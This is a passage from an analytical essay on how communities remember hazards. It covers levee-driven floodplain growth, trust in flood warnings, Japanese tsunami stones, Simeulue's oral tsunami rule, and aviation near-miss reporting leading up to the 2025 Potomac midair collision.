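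For some combinations of settings, two identical towns with the same average flooding could grow or collapse depending on when the floods happened to come. In one collapse, memory of flooding faded during long quiet periods while the town was still small, and people settled too close to the river.

### Building behind American levees

The first prediction is that building speeds up once a levee is in place. Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), used a national database of levees and decades of annual land-cover maps. They aligned the levees by year of construction and compared the growth of the total urban area behind them before and after. Urban area in the protected floodplains grew 62% faster after the levees were built than before.

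Growth in the surrounding counties also sped up, by 29%, so nearly half of the acceleration may have been unrelated to levees. Relative to the counties, the floodplain growth rate rose by about a quarter (1.62/1.29 = 1.26). Ding and colleagues interpret the difference as "a clear change in risk perception", but land-cover maps show only where people built, so they don't measure risk perception directly.

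The effect also varied widely around the national figure. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding and Lin report that some counties grew more slowly after a levee was built. Other levees protected farmland or floodplains that were already built up, and little new building followed. Ding and Lin also acknowledge that they measured urban growth, not the risk that came with it.

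The association weakened over time and has been reversed since the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues credit federal rules, including the flood insurance programme of 1968, a 1973 law that made insurance compulsory for many mortgage holders, and a 1977 executive order on floodplain management. The timing fits, but the best land behind levees may already have been built on by then. If the rules were responsible, they limited building on land that people may no longer have considered dangerous.

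The Flood Control Act of 1936 led to the largest expansion of levees in US history, protecting about 5% of the country's land. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) followed city neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010 and compared those just inside the edge of a protected area with those just outside, in bands of up to a mile. In 1940, homes inside were worth 15 to 21% less than those outside. They later caught up, and in some estimates overtook them. In a broader comparison within counties, the estimated gain from protection was about 15% in 1960 and 9% later.

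The results for population are less clear. At the edges of protected areas, neighbourhoods with levees became denser between 1950 and 2010. In the broader comparison, they gained people and homes for about four decades after the act but had fewer than expected by 2000. Higher prices therefore don't always mean that more people live at risk of flooding.

The model also predicts that floods that get past the defences will push people away for a while. Along a stretch of the Mississippi that flooded in 1993, population growth slowed just after the flood and sped up about a decade later, roughly as the model predicts, but the link with flooding was not statistically significant. Across US counties, population growth was higher where floods had done more property damage, though a growing county also has more property to damage. Preliminary results in *Flood Your Neighbors* suggest that flooded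 counties raised their levees after 1993, which supports the model's assumption about how communities respond to floods.

### Other reasons to live behind a levee

A levee makes the land behind it safer most of the time, so building there isn't necessarily risk compensation. A family that moves there may understand the remaining danger and consider the house worth it.

House prices suggest that buyers pay attention to flood risk. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared repeated sales of the same homes. Values rose by 3 to 4% in areas that levees protected, and fell by 1 to 5% in nearby areas where levees had increased the flood risk by pushing water toward homes. The rise in protected areas could be a fair price for the protection, or it could include some false confidence. To find out, researchers would have to compare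 the rise with the damage that the levees prevent.

Ouazad and Kahn come closer to separating the effect of belief from the effect of danger by studying prices at the edges of protected areas. They argue that the physical risk changes gradually across the edge while the official label changes abruptly, so a jump in prices there should come from the label. Prices also rose when they compared only places where the land's height above the nearest stream didn't differ significantly between the two sides. This is probably the best evidence that being told an area is protected changes behaviour.

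A household that drops its flood insurance behind an accredited levee may feel too safe, or it may simply no longer have to buy it. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), who study demand for flood insurance after levees are built, point out that building a levee and accrediting it with the federal government changes the flood risk, the price of insurance and the requirement to hold it.

Officials may also put levees where they expect growth, in which case the growth would have come anyway. In Ouazad and Kahn's data, the places that later got levees had a higher flood risk in 1940 and tended to have cheaper houses and lower population density. These places don't seem to have been booming already, although cheap land near a city can be where developers plan to build next.

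Once a levee has attracted some people to a floodplain, others follow for reasons unrelated to floods. After accounting for neighbourhoods' existing population, prices and expectations, Ouazad and Kahn found that levees made them significantly more attractive only in 1960. They attribute later inflows largely to people's preference for living where others already live. In their simulation of St. Louis, a levee that lasted ten years affected prices and population for more than five decades.

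People may also build on a floodplain without having forgotten or misjudged the danger, because they count on the government to protect them. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that might prefer that nobody built on a floodplain, but that will build levees once the houses are there, as builders know. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that could not commit in advance to limiting its levees drew three to four times as many people into the floodplain as one that could.

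Mapping a floodplain may attract building just outside its boundary, even without a levee. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that by 2019, 24% of the country's developed land was in zones bordering the mapped 100-year floodplain. It projects that about 22% of growth from 2020 to 2060 will be within 250 metres of that floodplain. Some builders may take the boundary to mean that the land outside is safe, but others may just want to be near the water without being subject to the floodplain's building rules.

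There is fairly good evidence that building behind American levees sped up until the 1970s. The evidence that a false sense of safety caused this is much weaker, since real protection, the expectation of rescue and the pull of existing neighbourhoods would all produce similar growth.

### Trust in warnings

In the models so far, a town that goes long enough without a flood loses its caution. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, added something that could keep it up. In their model, a town's preparedness, P, depends both on its memory of past floods, E, and on its trust in flood warnings, T:

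P = γ·E + (1 − γ)·T

They gave the two equal weight by setting γ at 0.5. Memory fades by 2.8% each year without flood damage. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a flood that nobody forecast, and stays the same in quiet years, so a town can remain prepared after everyone has forgotten the last flood.

Preparedness reduces flood damage only if a warning comes. After a warning, a town with preparedness P suffers 0.2^P of the full damage. Suppose a town has no memory of floods left but its trust in warnings is 0.8. Its preparedness is then 0.4, and it suffers 53% of the full damage. If four false alarms lower its trust to 0.4, its preparedness falls to 0.2 and the same flood does 72% of the full damage. If preparedness depended on memory alone, the town would suffer the full damage in both cases.

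In one simulation, a run of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust so much that a severe flood in year 452 did more damage than in the version with memory alone, even though forecasters had correctly warned of it. Trust mattered most in towns with high flood defences, where floods were so rare that people forgot them. Setting a lower probability threshold for warnings causes more false alarms but fewer missed floods. The best threshold depended on which of these mistakes reduced trust more, and this mattered more as forecasts became more accurate.

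Trust in a levee makes people less cautious in Viglione and colleagues' model, since it gives them no reason to act. In this one, people who trust warnings are better prepared because they move the car and leave the house when a warning comes.

Whether false alarms erode trust is disputed, and most of the research concerns tornadoes. One study that Sawada and colleagues review found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. In another, students' odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1% for every 1% rise in the false alarms they perceived. But an experiment on salting icy roads found very small effects, and in an online survey, people who perceived more false alarms did more to protect themselves. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not fully support their account of trust. It is also far from obvious that trust would last through several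 quiet decades, and warnings could not replace memory without it.

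## Tsunami stones in Japan and oral warnings on Simeulue

Large tsunamis can be decades apart, with no small ones in between to remind people of the danger. Some coastal communities have tried to preserve the memory by carving it in stone or singing it to their children. A warning that lasted after the witnesses had died would exceed the two-generation limit on memory that Fanta and colleagues found in Bohemian villages. But a memorial may only record who died, and few researchers have tested whether memorials save lives.

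### The stone at Aneyoshi

Tsunamis destroyed Aneyoshi, a fishing hamlet in Iwate prefecture in north-eastern Japan, in 1896 and again in 1933. After the second, the hamlet moved uphill and a stone was put up with the inscription "Do not build houses below this point". People obeyed it for about 80 years, and the tsunami of 11 March 2011 did not damage their houses. The New York Times reported this within six weeks, and the Japanese government mentioned the stone in its 2015 white paper on disasters.

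The houses survived because they stood high up, but it is harder to say whether the stone kept them there. Metoki (目時, 2026), in *A Study of Modern Tsunami Monuments Located in Iwate Prefecture*, suggests several other reasons why nobody moved back down. The hamlet was small, and the sea had wiped it out twice. The land below also came to hold a harbour, fishermen's huts, a campsite and, from 1982, a statue of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion, in memory of the dead. These new uses may have discouraged anyone from living there.

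Yoshihama, another Iwate village, moved uphill after the 1896 tsunami and survived those of 1933 and 2011 without severe damage. Its people turned the old village site into rice fields. A stone there honours the village head who led the work, but the fields alone would have given people a reason not to build there.

Aneyoshi is also famous because its story ended well. Other stones in Iwate carry similar instructions, including two in the village of Fudai that forbid building below the land the prefecture had approved for housing. To judge how well such stones work, researchers would have to count the places where people read similar instructions and built lower down anyway. In Massaki, further south, one resident regretted that people had built on the seaward side of a marker and lost their homes in 2011.

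### What the stones say and where they stand

Metoki, who works at the Iwate Prefectural Museum, made more than 50 survey trips and recorded 231 surviving tsunami monuments in the prefecture. They include 91 memorials to the dead, 105 commemorative stones and 31 plain markers of how far the water came.

Most of the stones from the decades after 1896 are memorials to the dead. The folklorist Yanagita Kunio complained that their inscriptions were in literary Chinese and that nobody stopped in front of them any more. After 1933, the Tokyo Asahi newspaper gave some of its readers' donations to the stricken towns for new stones, and the prefecture advised the towns to place them along the line the water had reached. Many of these stones carry practical advice. The inscription on one in Fudai is advice to gather on high ground after an earthquake, and to choose a nearby high place in advance because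 the wave will overtake anyone who runs far. A 1940 stone in Tanohata has much the same advice in the local dialect.

A stone at the old waterline marks how far an earlier tsunami reached, but the next one may go further. The 2011 disaster flooded or damaged 26 of the 34 monuments (76%) that stood at the limit of an earlier tsunami, compared with 56% of all monuments. Anyone who had run to one of those 26 and stopped there could have been caught. On Miyato, an island in neighbouring Miyagi prefecture, local tradition holds that a worn stone marks the limit of a tsunami in the year 869. Some residents parked their cars near it in 2011, and the water stopped at about that point. According to a pillar put up since then, a thousand people escaped safely because of the tradition, but a slightly larger wave would have reached anyone who stopped at the stone.

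At least 48 of the 231 stones are also no longer in their original place, often because of road works. Of these, 26 came from the newspaper's fund and so were probably meant to show the waterline. The Aneyoshi stone has also been moved, but uphill, so its instruction is still safe to follow. In the hamlet of Kawashiro, residents have already moved a marker of the 2011 waterline to a spot where more people will see it, so a visitor who took it literally would misjudge how far the water came.

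### Deaths in districts with and without stones

The most direct test of whether memorials save lives compares death rates. *東日本大震災における津波伝承知の減災効果* (roughly, "The effect of tsunami lore in reducing harm in the Great East Japan Earthquake"), by Kashima, Sato and Imamura (鹿島, 佐藤 and 今村), uses data on the town districts that the 2011 tsunami flooded in Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima prefectures. The data include each district's death rate, its number of tsunami stones and whether any of its place names came from a past tsunami.

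They first compared average death rates in districts with and without each kind of reminder. The only statistically significant difference was in Miyagi, where districts with stones had a higher death rate than those without (p = 0.003). Iwate showed the same pattern, but it could have been chance. Districts with stones presumably had higher death rates because people put the stones up where tsunamis had killed before, and those places were still dangerous in 2011.

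A fair comparison therefore has to allow for the danger. Kashima and colleagues did this with a regression, which in outline was:

death rate = b0 + b1·(maximum tsunami height) + b2·(tsunami place name: 1 or 0) + b3·(number of stones)

If stones saved lives, b3 would be negative, meaning that places with more stones had fewer deaths at the same tsunami height. In every version of the model, whether it covered a single prefecture, all three together or the rugged northern coast, tsunami height was the only significant variable. Neither stones nor place names were significantly associated with fewer deaths.

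Kashima and colleagues conclude that these reminders do not reduce casualties, but their result doesn't support that conclusion. They controlled only for tsunami height. Two districts with equally high water can differ in how much of their land floods, how far people live from a hill and how many of them are too old to climb it. The researchers suggest adding the flooded share of each district and social factors. They also counted all stones alike, whether the inscription listed the drowned or told people to run. The analysis gives no support to the idea that stones in general save lives, but it can't rule out that some do.

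### What survivors remembered

Surveys give more direct evidence of the mechanism, because they record what people knew and whether they fled. *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Sato and Imamura, 2020) reports on 357 survey replies from Rikuzentakada, in Iwate, and 981 from neighbouring Kesennuma, in Miyagi, collected five to seven years after the tsunami.

In Rikuzentakada, people were more likely to have evacuated if they knew about the 1933 tsunami, which multiplied the odds by 2.6, or often talked about disasters at home, which doubled them. Using the published model's coefficients, the predicted chance of having evacuated was 29% for someone with neither, 51% for someone who only knew about the 1933 tsunami, and 68% for someone with both. Awareness of tsunami stones made no significant difference, and neither did drills or hazard maps. The model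 was fairly weak, classifying only 61% of respondents correctly.

In Kesennuma, knowledge of past tsunamis did not predict how soon people left. People who felt in danger during the shaking, or who heard a forecast of the wave's height, left earlier. Sato and Imamura think the cities differed because fewer people in Kesennuma knew about the old tsunamis, and they note that Miyagi had no guidelines like Iwate's for the design, wording and placement of stones. But one analysis measured whether people left and the other measured when, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

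Metoki objects that the Rikuzentakada survey was a poor test of stones. Only 31 of the 357 respondents lived in the two areas where several stones stood. The list of stones also included a shrine plaque whose only possible reference to the 1896 tsunami was on the back, where visitors could not read it.

Metoki went to Massaki for a better test. The village had put up 28 markers after 1933 to show how far the 1896 and 1933 tsunamis reached. Eighteen remain, and most of the others had disappeared before 2011. A resident thought that road workers had removed one and never put it back. In July 2022 Metoki sent a questionnaire to all 1,292 households and received 730 replies.

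The markers played little part in the escape. Only six people, under 1% of those who answered about 2011, headed for a marker or something like it, while 42% headed for high ground. When asked how they knew a tsunami was coming, 58% cited intuition and 5% cited stones or tradition. On average, respondents had known fewer than two of the 18 markers before 2011, usually the ones near their homes. Metoki suggests that the markers may have contributed to that "intuition" without people noticing, but a questionnaire can't show whether they did.

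All these surveys covered only survivors. If people who knew nothing about past tsunamis were more likely to stay and drown, the surveys understate how much that knowledge helped. The respondents also relied on memories of a frightening hour years earlier, and in Massaki their average age was 69.

### The rule on Simeulue

The best example of a warning that saved lives comes from Simeulue, an island about 100 km long off the west coast of Sumatra in Indonesia. A strong earthquake on 4 January 1907 set off a tsunami that killed 50 to 70% of the islanders, according to *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026). Survivors called it the smong, and taught their children and grandchildren to run to the hills at once if the ground shook hard and the sea then drew back.

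Families repeated the rule in stories and songs. One man remembered his grandmother telling it while she rocked him to sleep in a cloth swing. The songs present the danger as part of life, with lines such as "Smong is your bath, Earthquake is your cradle". In the 1990s, someone added the date 1907 to victims' graves.

On 26 December 2004 an even larger earthquake struck less than 50 km from the island. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues (2006) report in *How an Oral History Saved Thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* that waves of more than 10 metres hit Langi, in the north, less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. In the more populous south, the waves averaged 3 metres and destroyed whole villages. All the survivors the researchers interviewed knew about the 1907 tsunami and what to do.

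The usual figure for Simeulue is seven deaths in a population of about 83,000, or one in 12,000, but sources disagree about whether it covers one tsunami or two. McAdoo and colleagues count seven deaths from the tsunamis of December 2004 and March 2005 combined. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* attributes seven to the December tsunami alone. It also cites government figures from December 2005 of 44 dead and one missing, which may include people killed by the March earthquake. Even 44 deaths would be only one in 1,900 people, while the government counted almost 130,000 dead in Aceh, the province that includes Simeulue.

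The islanders needed nearby hills as well as the rule to run uphill, since ten minutes at a brisk walk covers about 900 metres. Hills alone were not enough, because Simeulue had the same hills in 1907, when half the population or more died. But the 1907 waves may have been higher, and most islanders in 2004 lived where the waves were fairly low. Even those lower waves flattened villages, so staying at home would have been very dangerous.

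McAdoo and colleagues contrast the island with Jantang, on the Aceh mainland, which had far more casualties. People there must have felt the earthquake too, but the comparison would be stronger if the two places had faced equally high waves and had equally easy routes to safety. The short warning time favours the rule over technology, because a warning system that took 15 minutes to respond would have been too late for Langi.

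Almost everyone on Simeulue survived, so interviewing only survivors is less of a problem there than in Japan. It is harder to find people who didn't know the rule to compare them with. The closest example is a man who had moved from Nias, another Indonesian island, and had heard the story only from neighbours. He didn't believe it, and when the others ran to the hills he went to the shore to check. He saw a dark wave coming, climbed a coconut tree, survived the first wave and then ran. This is only one man's account, but it suggests that people may not follow a warning they don't trust.

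That trust may be changing. Some younger islanders told the researchers that they believed the family stories only after seeing video of the 2004 tsunami, and that they now check social media to see how strong an earthquake was. Someone who stops to do that after a long, violent tremor uses up part of the ten minutes they have to escape. The researchers conducted 35 interviews and found people through recommendations that began with keepers of the tradition, so the study probably overrepresents those who care about it.

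### What brings attention back

Anniversaries renew attention to a disaster. *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Collective Disaster Event Cognition in the Digital Sphere* (Saito, Takano and colleagues, 2026) tracked Google searches about the 2011 disaster until 2025, supplemented by Wikipedia page views. Searches rose in the anniversary month each year, and more so for major anniversaries such as the fifth and tenth. They also rose after other large earthquakes, including those in Kumamoto in 2016 and on the Noto Peninsula in 2024. Interest was lower further from the affected coast.

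These effects can overlap. For example, a strong earthquake off Fukushima in February 2021, a month before the tenth anniversary, may have added to that year's peak.

Later disasters also revive older memories offline. After the 2011 tsunami, two districts in the town of Hirono, in northern Iwate, began holding services for people who had died in 1933. A community in Yamagata prefecture, on the opposite coast, was not hit in 2011, but in 2013 it put up a stone to explain two worn gravestones that local tradition links to a tsunami in 1833.

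But a new disaster can displace the memory of an older one as well as revive it. In Massaki, 84% of respondents said the 2011 waterline was the one to use as a guide in the next tsunami, although earlier tsunamis had reached further inland in some places on that coast. On average, people there had learned of fewer than one additional marker each in the 11 years since the disaster.

Saito and colleagues measured searches, so their results can't show whether anyone packed an emergency bag or planned a route uphill in March. Stated plans are not much better evidence. In *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities, Nias, Indonesia*, 77% of those interviewed said they would go to higher ground at once after more than 20 seconds of strong shaking, but 30% said they would wait for government orders. Those figures total more than 100%, so some people must have said both.

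### Which features seem to matter

The history of the word "smong" suggests that a name for a danger does little to protect people unless it comes with an instruction. According to *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, the word already meant tsunami before 1907, but it doesn't seem to have carried any safety advice then. Islanders died in huge numbers that year, and far fewer died in 2004, when they also had a rule to follow. Japanese place names had no effect, which supports the same conclusion, though both comparisons leave a lot uncontrolled.

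Repetition has somewhat better support, mainly from the family conversations in Rikuzentakada and the lullabies on Simeulue. It can work within a few years. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* cites about 2,900 Japanese schoolchildren who fled to the hills in 2011 without waiting for adults, following a principle their schools had taught only since 2005.

The effect of repeated ceremonies is harder to judge. People in Fudai and in Yagi, a part of Hirono, have gathered every year in front of a stone to remember those killed by the 1933 tsunami, which took 135 lives in Fudai and 91 in Yagi. In 2011 Hirono had no deaths and Fudai had one person missing. But Fudai had also built a floodgate and a seawall, and Yagi used to hold an evacuation drill just before its service, so the low losses can't be credited to the ceremonies alone.

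What people repeat also matters, because the stones they visit most are often those with the least advice on what to do. During the Bon festival for the dead in August 2023, Metoki checked 250 monuments and found offerings or other signs of care at 55. Most of the 55 were memorials to the dead, and none were plain waterline markers. One resident, who didn't know what a stone was for, prayed at it because it was inscribed as a memorial.

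The case for tying a warning to where people build or run rests largely on Aneyoshi and Simeulue. A rule about where to build has one advantage over a rule about when to run, because once the houses are uphill, nobody has to remember anything in the ten minutes after an earthquake. Students at the high school in Yamada, another Iwate town, have tried to combine the two kinds of reminder for people who still live or work lower down. Each year a new class studies the local stones and guides residents around them, and in 2024 one of the tours included a walk from a stone up to the current evacuation site. Ten people took part that year.

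## Near-misses and near-miss reporting in aviation

The tsunami warnings in Japan and on Simeulue came from disasters that had killed much of a community. A near-miss kills no one, and people may not even agree that it was a warning. Airlines have had to learn from near-misses because accidents have become too rare for them to learn much from. Downer (2017), reviewing a study of airline safety investigators, points out that commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, a rate that would mean more than 7,000 a year today. In 2016, scheduled US airlines had no fatalities for the sixth year in a row.

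### Why near-misses can be reassuring

Some near-misses are obvious. In 1989 a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and guests ran screaming into the street. But Downer observes that a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never notice the danger, and the mistake may leave no trace.

People who notice a near-miss may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near-miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near-miss, and so avoided failure by luck, about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed.

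In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures, but only one group read a further paragraph about near-misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable. A house that stands through ten storms may be well built, and each storm gives its owner some evidence of that. But suppose a storm has a 20% chance of dropping a tree on the house, and the tree falls the other way. If a similar tree is still standing, the chance in the next storm is still 20%.

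*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) applied the idea to natural hazards. Occupational Health & Safety reported in *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) that both professional risk experts and members of the public protected themselves less after a near-miss with a flood or hurricane.

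Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in a 2012 paper that people took more risk when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged them to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

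Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near-miss "resilient" when people take it as proof that the system works, and "vulnerable" when it shows them how close they came to harm. For example, residents who hear only that a hurricane weakened before landfall may relax. If they also hear that a falling tree crushed an empty car next door, they have a reason to worry about the next storm. Dillon believes that a near-miss changes how much harm people expect from a hazard, but not how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the odds won't help much, but describing what nearly happened might.

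AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* overstates the evidence when it calls the research "unequivocal" that people find near-misses more reassuring than alarming. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter, whose 1998 study Dillon recounts, found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. Choices in an experiment also demand less of people than real evacuations do, and the experiments did not follow people over the years, so they provide no half-life for the false reassurance.

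### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

A near-miss can also alarm the people involved without anyone else learning from it. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic controllers and narrowly missed Mount Weather in Virginia. The pilots told their company, which had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

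The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone crews can report an unsafe event or a hazard online or by post. Some reports arrive through airlines' own programmes.

NASA receives the reports because people may hesitate to confess a mistake to the FAA, which can punish them. FAA Safety Briefing (2010) describes NASA as a "non-regulatory third party" that removes identifying details before passing anything on. The FAA pays for the system and provides the immunity.

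That immunity is limited. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that the FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- They broke the rule by accident.
- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.
- They sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

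Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. They combine reports about the same event. NASA then returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, removes all identifying details and destroys the original. NASA says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, analysts alert an organisation that can fix it. NASA cannot order a correction. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could mistake for part of an active taxiway. Less urgent lessons go into a monthly newsletter, and about 7% of reports enter the public database, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

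By the end of 2023, NASA's aviation reporting system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023. These figures don't measure the system's effect on accidents. That effect is hard to isolate because the system opened to the whole country at once, leaving no group of airlines without it for comparison, and because aircraft, training and air traffic control were all changing over the same decades.

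Aviation near-miss reports can't measure risk directly, and neither can counts of AI incidents. The FAA warns in its guidance that the reports cover only some events, because some people don't know about the reporting system and others don't think an event is serious enough to report. Some people may file reports mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule.

### Which near-misses made airlines safer

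A better test is whether airlines had fewer accidents after near-misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 with a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts of rare events. In outline, such a model looks like this:

ln(expected accidents at airline i in period t) = a(i) + b1·A + b2·O + b3·D + b4·H

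A is the airline's own past accidents, and O is other airlines' accidents. D is past near-misses that were obviously dangerous, and H is past near-misses that looked harmless. a(i) accounts for permanent differences between airlines, so the model compares each airline with itself over time. A negative b means accidents fell after that kind of experience. For example, if b3 were −0.05, each additional obvious near-miss would be associated with about 5% fewer accidents.

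Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near-misses with obvious danger, but not after near-misses without clear warnings of danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near-miss only if it belonged to a recognised category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before. An airline that learns this way will tend to miss a new kind of danger until it causes a crash.

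The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists near-misses such as faulty cockpit displays, a pilot falling ill, taxiway congestion and false alarms. These are easy to dismiss because they are common and usually end well. Madsen cites research that found crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. No airline could investigate all of these errors in depth, so airlines have to decide which ones matter.

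Counting near-misses doesn't show how dangerous an airport is. A study described by Georgetown University counted how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision during a single month. It happened 21 times in Atlanta and six times in Minneapolis, with no collisions. Atlanta might be more dangerous, or its pilots and controllers might be better at working close together. The comparison also depends on the measure used. The university says these events were 31% more frequent in Atlanta, but its own counts give a rate of 8.3 per 100,000 aircraft interactions there and 9.3 in Minneapolis.

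An unsafe habit can look like skill until conditions change. In March 2000 the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. Such approaches had worked before, but this time the plane went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The researchers treat it as a clear case of normalisation of deviance, a pattern also seen in NASA's loss of two space shuttles.

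Madsen and colleagues provide the best evidence here that near-misses can improve safety, but their study is observational. An airline tends to do better after an unusually bad year by chance alone. Regulators may also have forced airlines to act on the obvious near-misses, in which case the improvement would reflect compliance more than learning. But chance does not easily explain why airlines improved only after obvious near-misses, and this result fits the experiments on framing.

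### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates US air accidents but does not regulate airlines.

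The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac River, where its ceiling was 200 feet (61 metres). The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at that ceiling over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller further out over the river, and the chart set no limit on how far out a helicopter could fly. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

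The controller relied on the helicopter crew to see the jet and keep clear of it, a practice called visual separation. The crew twice reported having the jet in sight, but had not positively identified it. The NTSB's chair told Congress that visual separation had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

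After the collision, analysts searched radar data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found that helicopters and commercial planes near the airport had come within one nautical mile (1.9 km) horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably not near-misses, since the pilots may have seen each other and kept a safe distance. That explanation is less convincing for the 85 closest encounters, which occurred about once for every 11,000 commercial takeoffs and landings.

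Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport.

| Record | Close calls reported | Period | Who could see the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through their airlines | 85 | February 2020 – October 2024 | The airline concerned and an FAA data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 | January 2011 – August 2023 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
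| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 | March 2013 – March 2024 | FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 33 | 1988 – 2024 | Public, with names removed |
| Army near-miss reports | 0 | October 2019 – February 2025 | Army |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are separate counts that happen to match. Some events may appear in several rows, so adding the rows could count them more than once. The NTSB concluded that people had reported an average of more than one close call a month in the four years before the collision.

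### Why the warnings changed so little

Institutions may remember near-misses only if someone has to read the records and decide what to do. The FAA had the radar data all along, for example, but nobody routinely counted the close encounters before the collision. The data also showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months to the end of January 2025 exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

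The Army knew even less, because it did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and some cockpit alerts but could not see the radar counts. Helicopter operators were often unaware that their aircraft had set off collision alerts in passing planes.

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. During a descent, it gives no such instructions below 900 feet, so it could not register the danger near Reagan National, where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. Anyone who checked this alarm, the most obvious one, might have been reassured, because it went off 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, which put the airport 114th out of 257.

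FAA staff reviewed some of the records. An automated tool that scans radar data flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers reported close calls over much of the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken the rules. But aircraft can come dangerously close even when everyone follows the rules, especially where a permitted helicopter route runs under a landing path.

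The airport's controllers had recognised the danger years earlier. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, controllers formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members recalled no formal reply, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB could not find any documents recording the requests or the answers.

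The group later proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA's charting office received the request in 2023 and declined to add them, saying that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.

These controllers remembered the 2013 near-miss. They had read the evidence and decided what to do, but they could not change the route, and the managers who could did not have to answer them. By the definition of institutional memory used here, the FAA had nevertheless lost the lesson because it no longer acted on it.

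FAA rules already required regional directors to review helicopter charts every year, and such a review might have forced a decision. But the agency could not produce records of any such review for the Washington area.

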